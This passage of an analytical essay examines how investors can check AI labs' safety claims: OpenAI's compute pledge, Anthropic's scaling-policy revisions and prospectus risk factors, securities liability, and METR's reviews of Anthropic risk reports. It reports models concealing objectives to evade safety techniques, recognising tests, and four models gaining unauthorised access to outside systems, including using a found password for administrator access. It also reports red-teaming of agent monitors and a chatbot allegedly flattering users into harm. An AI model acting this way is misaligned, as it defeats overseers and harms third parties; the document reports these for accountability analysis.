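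The pledge covers only the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would not grow with the company. The pledge also has no schedule. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year, and its total then doubled annually. Over four years it would use 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. If the pledge meant 20 units every year, alignment research would receive 80 units, or 5.3% of the total. If it meant 20 units spread over the four years, the share would be 1.3%. In either case, an investor who remembered only "20% of OpenAI's computing power" would have greatly overestimated the share.

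*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One of them said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. OpenAI, which had just disbanded the team, did not respond to Kahn. Leike wrote when he resigned that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

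Senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it planned to honour the pledge (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI answered that it would continue to uphold it over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). It added that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. That description is broader than the 2023 wording, which named superintelligence alignment and described the safety of current products as separate work. The reading most favourable to OpenAI gives it until July 2027 to deliver, so nobody can yet prove a breach.

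OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation in October 2024, less than five months after Kahn's article, and agreed in March 2025 to raise up to $40 billion at $300 billion. Investors in either round could have asked for the allocation records. Kahn's sources said OpenAI reassessed the budget every quarter and had a separate process for extra requests, so the company should have had figures for each team and a list of refused requests. With those records and an inventory of the computing power secured by July 2023, an accountant could have calculated the team's share in a day or two. It isn't publicly known whether any investor asked.

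Some investors may not have wanted to check whether labs kept their safety promises. Chips used for alignment research aren't available to train or run products, so breaking a safety promise can make a company more valuable, at least for a while. An investor who discovers false revenue has lost money and has a reason to complain, but one who discovers that a lab has quietly moved its chips from safety to products may welcome the change.

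### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build a more dangerous model before it could meet the safeguards for that model's level. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as when a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help keep the company to its mission.

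| Date | What Anthropic committed to | Money raised around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023, version 1.0 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Up to $4 billion from Amazon, announced six days later |
| October 2024, version 2.0 | The same, but Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Another $4 billion from Amazon the next month |
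| May 2025, version 2.2 | The same, but security at the third level need not stop the most sophisticated insiders | $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation, four months later |
| February 2026, version 3.0 | No general promise to pause alone | $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, announced 12 days earlier |

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated the steps it would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. It would still delay development if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant, but Anthropic itself would judge whether both conditions held. It also promised regular risk reports, some with external review, and a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

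Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. A single company might need government help to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against a hostile state. And if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not have helped anyone.

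Critics had already objected to earlier revisions, and according to Longterm Wiki, one rating of the policy fell from 2.2 to 1.9. After version 3.0, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that triggers an alarm. Other critics argued that Anthropic had known in 2023 that rivals might not pause, and that a promise to stop is worth little if it lapses when stopping becomes expensive.

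Anthropic's policy argument may be correct, since a pause by one developer could leave the world no safer, but the critics are right that the original promise gave little protection to anyone relying on it. An investor or employee who relied on the pause commitment in 2023 had no way to enforce it. This was clear from the text, which let Anthropic judge its own compliance and let its board rewrite the rules. An investor could have asked for a contractual right to advance notice of any change, or for a veto.

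Investors in the $380 billion round could simply have asked whether Anthropic planned to change the policy. The new version must have been nearly finished when the company announced the round. Anthropic may have told them about it, but there is no public record that it did.

### What the public bought

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, leaving the price and number of shares blank until later amendments. Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that Anthropic expected a price of $70 to $78 a share, then priced the offering at $83 on 18 November. It also increased the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares, which made the sale worth about $81 billion and the company about $1.5 trillion.

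Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the offering was the largest ever and that Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors.

The new shareholders own about 5% of the company and have little control over it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the voting power on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so it can outvote all other shareholders combined.

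Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it may be a weaker check on commercial pressure than Anthropic's description suggests. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust resembles a body for good corporate governance more than one for AI safety.

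Anthropic had made public statements about the trust for years, but until the S-1 became public, outsiders could not tell whether the founders would be able to outvote other shareholders after the offering. In a report published while the draft was still confidential, PitchBook (2026) treated founder control and the trust's future status as "binary unknowns". The S-1 settled both.

### The warnings about misalignment

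A prospectus must describe the main risks to an investment, known as risk factors. Anthropic's risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for the rocket and AI company SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

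Some of the less dramatic warnings are more useful to an investor judging a safety claim. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

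Such a decline would weaken every later claim that a model had passed its alignment tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned. If the tests catch 80% of misaligned models and never fail a good one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being misaligned. If the tests catch only 30%, that chance is about 7%, not much below the original 10%. The company could truthfully report a pass in both cases, so investors also need to know how often the tests catch models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned.

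Anthropic's models also do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. The company warns that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. An investor could ask what share of the safety research Anthropic's staff check by hand, and how often they find a problem.

Anthropic also reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Only someone with the full logs could check that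 safety claim.

Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If the damage exceeded both the insurance and the company's assets, the people harmed would bear the rest, so even a well-informed shareholder has less reason to worry about such an incident than the public does. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

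Readers disagreed about how frank these warnings were. Mills called them the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary business problem. They were using different standards, since the warnings are extreme compared with other companies' filings but don't convey how likely Anthropic's chief executive thinks the danger is. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, whereas the statement that AI "could" pose an existential risk would be just as true if the probability were one in a million.

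### Who checks a prospectus

The SEC had Anthropic's draft prospectus for almost five months before the company published it. The cover page states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that telling investors otherwise is a crime. An SEC reviewer might ask Anthropic to explain how it measures alignment, but would not repeat the measurement.

The SEC waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before it releases its correspondence with a company, so its questions to Anthropic will not be public before mid-December. *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts formally marketing the shares to investors. Buyers in Anthropic's offering had 23 days to read the published filing before the shares were priced.

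Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley headed the list of underwriters, which investigate partly to protect themselves from liability. Their lawyers usually write a letter saying that nothing they found led them to believe the prospectus was misleading. But underwriters generally earn their fees only if the sale goes ahead. Interviewing managers about an alignment test is also a weaker check than repeating the test. It isn't public whether Anthropic's underwriters hired anyone to test its models.

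Auditors give an opinion on a company's accounts. They would consider a misaligned model if it led to a lawsuit or a loss that belonged in the accounts, but they don't certify the company's description of how the model behaves.

Under the Securities Act, underwriters can generally rely on the audited accounts in a prospectus, and on any other part that a named expert has certified, unless they have reason to doubt it. They have to investigate everything else themselves. An outside AI evaluator could in principle agree to be named as the expert for a section of safety results. It would then be liable for errors in that section, which would make its judgement more credible and its fee much higher. No AI evaluator is publicly known to have taken this role.

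### Liability for a false safety statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue if a registration statement contained a false statement of an important fact, or left out a fact needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. Buyers don't have to prove that the company knew about the problem. Someone who paid $83 for an Anthropic share and sold it at $60 after the truth emerged could claim up to $23. If every buyer in the offering had done the same, the claims could total up to about $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce the amount by proving that part of the fall had other causes.

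This protection is limited. Buyers must show that their own shares came from the registered offering, which becomes difficult once early investors' shares start trading alongside them. They must also sue within a year of when they discovered the problem, or should have, and no later than three years after the offering. If a hidden flaw in Anthropic's alignment tests came to light in 2030, it would be too late to bring a Section 11 claim.

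Investors who sue over statements in blog posts, interviews and later reports usually do so under a different rule, Rule 10b-5. It also covers sales of shares in private companies, so it would apply to OpenAI's funding rounds. Investors generally have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss.

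Under both rules, companies are safest when they are vague. Courts often dismiss legal claims based on general assurances because no reasonable investor would rely on such assurances. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against JPMorgan Chase partly because phrases such as "highly disciplined" risk management were too general to mislead anyone. The table shows how a court would probably treat some invented statements about AI.

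| Statement | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "We take safety extremely seriously." | Too vague to support a claim |
| "We believe this is our best-aligned model." | An opinion, but misleading if the company did not believe it or had done none of the testing investors would expect |
| "We will pause if our safeguards fall behind." | A promise, which is fraudulent only if the company did not mean to keep it or hid serious obstacles |
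| "The model disobeyed a shutdown order in 60 of 2,000 tests." | A fact, false if the count is wrong and misleading if the company left out worse results |

The second row follows *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision holding that a sincere opinion can still mislead if it omits important facts about its basis. "We believe our model is aligned" could therefore create liability if nobody had tested the model. It would be much harder to sue a company that had run weak tests and believed the results.

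Specific safety figures can expose a company to shareholder lawsuits, as they did for the coal company Massey Energy. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines in West Virginia killed 29 people. Massey had advertised its accident rates as evidence that it put safety first, and shareholders alleged that the rates were false. A federal court allowed their case to proceed, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million. If Massey had only called safety its top priority, the shareholders would have had a weaker case. This gives a careful AI company's lawyers an unfortunate reason to remove numbers from its safety statements.

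Courts are stricter about warnings that present a past event as only a possibility. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California revived a claim that Google's parent, Alphabet, had warned investors about security failures in general terms after discovering one. After that decision, Anthropic would have taken a risk by warning only that its models *might* enter other people's systems. That may be one reason it disclosed the four incidents, though it also had its own reasons to be open and a history of publishing unflattering results.

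### The eight states' suits against OpenAI

Customers and state governments can challenge safety statements without securities law. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. They allege that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states say that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and imitate compassion, and that the chatbot has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others.

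OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections, including parental controls and break reminders, and would continue to work with experts. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it added that "no system can be perfect". No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations.

Like the Texas case against Pieces, these suits rest on consumer protection laws. In many states, an attorney general does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that a particular customer relied on its words. A statement too vague to support a shareholder lawsuit may still be deceptive under these laws if it gives parents the wrong impression about a product. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are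 aligned with human values. A court that agreed would have to decide what counts as a demonstration, and developers have no agreed test.

For OpenAI's investors, the suits are both a financial risk and a possible source of evidence. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that they followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. If the cases proceed, the states can demand internal test results and messages about known risks, and some of these may become public. An investor could have requested the same documents before investing and compared them with what OpenAI was telling parents.

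The documents would also matter to future shareholders. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted its own S-1, but that an offering might be some way off. If OpenAI goes ahead, its prospectus will have to describe any important lawsuits, and buyers will be able to sue if it contains false statements about ChatGPT's safety.

### Does a prospectus discipline safety claims?

Supporters of disclosure can point to Anthropic's filing, which gave the public a precise account of who controls the company, a description of serious incidents and an admission that alignment may become harder to measure. A company has more reason to get such statements right in a filing, where it risks a lawsuit, than in a blog post.

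The opposing view is that risk factors protect the company more than its investors. If Anthropic warns of a danger that later occurs, shareholders will find it hard to argue that they didn't know. The company therefore has a reason to list every conceivable risk, but little reason to say which are likely. A long list of warnings isn't strong evidence of candour, and a reader learns more from the four incidents than from warnings about what AI might do.

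Risk factors also don't require the company to do anything. Anthropic told investors that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if its evaluations show that more testing is needed, and that this could harm its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). In 2023 it had committed to pause in some circumstances. The S-1's wording would be accurate whether Anthropic delayed every model or none. Mowshowitz reads the filing as confirming that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own.

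The first argument is stronger for facts, because the threat of liability gives a company good reason to report an incident accurately. The second is stronger for promises, because the same threat encourages the company to replace "will" with "may" in its promises. Someone who wants to know whether Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model will learn more from its past release decisions than from the S-1.

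The warnings do not seem to have put many buyers off, since Anthropic sold more shares than planned at a price above its range. Investors may have read them and decided that the expected profits were worth the risk, or assumed that a catastrophe would hurt everyone equally, whether or not they owned shares. Will Hobbs, the chief investment officer of Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was too high, but the uncertainties he named were Anthropic's protection from competitors and the size of its market.

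Now that Anthropic is listed, it has to publish regular reports and update its risk factors when they change materially, but it has no general duty to announce every bad test result. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* that investors can sue over an omission under Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company said misleading. If Anthropic stopped publishing an alignment measure because the results were getting worse, shareholders might therefore have no claim. They could propose that it report a fixed set of measures every quarter, but the founders, with 50.1% of the votes, could defeat the proposal.

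## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's shareholders can't repeat its safety tests, but Anthropic has let the Berkeley nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examine some of the evidence behind its risk reports. A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much danger its models pose. METR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can read what a reviewer with private access concluded about the argument.

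### Anthropic's argument in February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under version 3 of its scaling policy. One of the four dangers it covers is that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic feared that very rapid progress in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself could upset the balance of power between countries, or that an AI with dangerous goals could use the new technology to cause enormous harm. It argued that the risk of such a catastrophe was very low for the time being:

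1. Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model, so a case that covered it would also cover the weaker ones.
2. AI research was the field Anthropic understood best, and could serve as an early proxy for other fields.
3. Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point where it could fully automate AI research.
4. As long as that was true, Anthropic could consider the risk low.

Most of the evidence concerned the third step, and much of it was weak. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21 out of 45 hard software problems, which left room for improvement. But it had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research tests, so those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided that only a score below 0.6 could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic estimated, with low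 confidence, that its models had improved at a fairly steady pace over the past year.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its technical staff whether, within three months and with better supporting software, Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the context to set priorities.

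### What METR found

METR began its official review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement to the report. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress, the survey questions, and details of how Anthropic had followed up with respondents. METR also drew on material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

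The lowest probability survey respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. The result would therefore have been the same whether all 16 thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher or a 1% chance, and a 40% chance would be a poor basis for calling a risk very low.

Five of the 16 had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review.

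METR pointed out that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results in one direction. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, though it had received only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the wording might have influenced staff, because the introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling a danger level in or out, and the key table covered capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR's own randomised trials had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

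The fourth step would have been flawed even with better survey answers. AI could speed up progress enormously by running every experiment and analysing every result, even if people still chose the direction of the research. Anthropic's own definition of the dangerous capability, given in the same report, includes AI that can "dramatically accelerate" research without fully automating it. The second step also needed more support. METR thought AI research was probably a good early proxy, but Anthropic had not explicitly argued for this.

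| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Did METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of research | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
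| The risk would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence "inadequate to establish" it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because its own tests had shown the limits of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research.

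The second of these reasons relies on evidence that became available only after Anthropic had released the model, so such evidence cannot help anyone decide whether to release one. METR had already relied on similar evidence in March, when it reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use. Newer models also often recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

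On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make two corrections. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one survey respondent had never answered the question, and to add that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements to the supporting software. These corrections would not have resolved METR's larger objections, all of which remain in the updated version. METR advised Anthropic to survey more people in neutral language, let respondents choose a probability below 1%, and track earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently the company turns computing power into better models.

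Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it had let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. Anthropic did not block or redact the review, and METR published both versions on 8 May.

### The August report and a factor of two

Anthropic's next report came out on 14 August 2026. In the 186-page report, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software.

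The most important claim for METR was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped it up considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

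The difference matters because the danger threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a factor of two. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as Anthropic's models progressing as much in one year as they otherwise would in two, with automated research plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of the methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double speed, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Once it has, it plans to strengthen security and monitoring and to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports.

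From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that the models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

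The main measurement was an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and progressed twice as fast with it.

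METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. Data on unreleased models made that hard to believe, which shows what private access can add.

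Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a lab sped up its research could help others do the same. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers in November still had to trust its judgement about data that only METR and Anthropic had seen. In May, readers had been able to follow METR's criticism of the survey line by line.

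### METR staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started. Anthropic wanted the public to be able to hold it accountable, but said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the material could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

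Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the main terms. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

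These terms are considerably better for METR than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) prepared *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the earlier terms, although METR published it five days after the announcement. They call the review "relatively lightweight".

| METR's work | Staff | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
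|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report's section on automated research | A small team | A private supplement and answers to questions | Could veto the review or redact sensitive information |
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment | Three authors | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Assessment of research speed, August to October | Equivalent to 2.5 full-time | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
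| Embedded team, announced in October | Six | Internal tools, offices and staff | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories |

The new terms have not yet been seriously tested. Although the November assessment came out after the announcement, Anthropic could still redact any non-public information in it. METR will be in a stronger position if it can publish a finding that embarrasses Anthropic and falls outside the agreed categories. How much stronger depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets "model architecture", since a lot of evidence about a model's safety also reveals something about how it works.

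Access also doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. The six METR employees cannot watch everything at a company of Anthropic's size, so they have to choose what to examine, and they need to do so without relying on suggestions from Anthropic's staff.

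### METR's money and independence

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment of research speed, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. This makes it less financially dependent on Anthropic's goodwill than auditors who rely on clients' fees often are, but it still depends on Anthropic for access.

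In September, soon after Amodei's promise, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, the shared office that Redwood Research ran. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

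Some of the ties also complicated Open Philanthropy's grants. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the center in 2022, when Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, was one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives. Cotra also used to work at Open Philanthropy.

METR's record is some evidence that these ties have not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. It found serious faults in the February report while Anthropic still had a veto, and in November it questioned whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating when it reviewed the report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and the February and August sections on automated research. It may have been right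 each time, but no one has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to use.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its supervisor, Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome report. It would have to do so publicly, which would hurt a company that advertises its openness, but much less than delaying a major model would. METR has said in the past that it did not claim to have audited anyone or to provide meaningful oversight.

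An evaluator with this much access also becomes a target for attackers, so a lab has to worry about the evaluator's security as well as its own. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for accessing public models, and in the other they probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

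Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

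The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record does not settle which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish someone for mishandling secrets, even if the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But employees who can't tell which conversations are allowed will tend to say less, whatever OpenAI's motives were. An agreement with an evaluator should therefore state in writing what staff may share and through which channels, and protect those who follow it. OpenAI and METR still do some work together. On 22 October METR published the results of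 a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

### What investors and startups could use

No investor is publicly known to have used METR's reviews to decide whether to buy shares in Anthropic, though the reviews were available in time. METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, before the company's $30 billion round, and released its November 2026 findings 13 days before Anthropic priced its public offering.

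The November findings might have encouraged some buyers, because a lab that improves its models twice as fast may earn more and get further ahead of its rivals. The same speedup can also be a safety concern. An investor who cared about both returns and safety could have used the reviews to prepare questions, starting with whether Anthropic believed it had crossed its threshold and what it would do if it had.

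Large private investors could also ask for the unredacted report, which the public can't get. Comparing it with the public version takes a day or two and needs no new tests. In August 2026, this comparison would have shown that Anthropic was less certain in private than "not yet by a factor of 2" suggested.

A small startup could not afford a team like the one inside Anthropic, and METR probably would not have the staff to provide one. The assessment of research speed took about 1,100 hours, more than 14 times as long as technology investors typically spend on all their checks for a deal. At an assumed $200 an hour, it would have cost $220,000, not counting Anthropic's staff time.

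Cheaper parts of METR's work would suit a startup better. One person spending two weeks on a written safety argument and the private evidence behind it would cost about $16,000 at the same rate. A three-week attack on the product, like METR's on Anthropic's monitoring, would add $24,000. Together they would cost less than 1% of a $5 million funding round. The startup would first have to write down its argument as separate claims, with the evidence for each, which many startups have probably never done. A reviewer could then find a flaw like the one in Anthropic's survey within hours by reading the questions.

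The review terms matter more for a startup, because its reviewer is likely to need the fee. The lead investor could choose and pay the reviewer, and the contract could copy Anthropic's October terms, with no veto and a short list of permitted redactions. The contract should also let the reviewer tell every investor in the round whether a redaction affected the conclusions.

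## Certificates, insurance and independent audits

A startup that can't afford a review by METR could instead show investors a certificate, an insurance policy or an audit report. Several funds and customers can then rely on one check, and no single fund has to pay for it or risk losing the deal while waiting for the result. The check's value depends on what the examiner tested and who chose the examiner.

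### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 cover

Many companies ask a software startup for a SOC 2 report before they buy from it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed SOC 2 for firms that handle other firms' data. The startup describes its system and lists its security measures, known as controls, such as deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves. An independent accounting firm examines the controls and writes an opinion. The opinion in a Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and in a Type II report it also covers whether they worked over several months.

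SOC 2 is mainly about protecting data. It has an optional category for whether a system processes information accurately, but it sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require anyone to test an AI model by attacking it. A startup whose filter stopped no attacks could receive a clean report if it protected its customers' data well.

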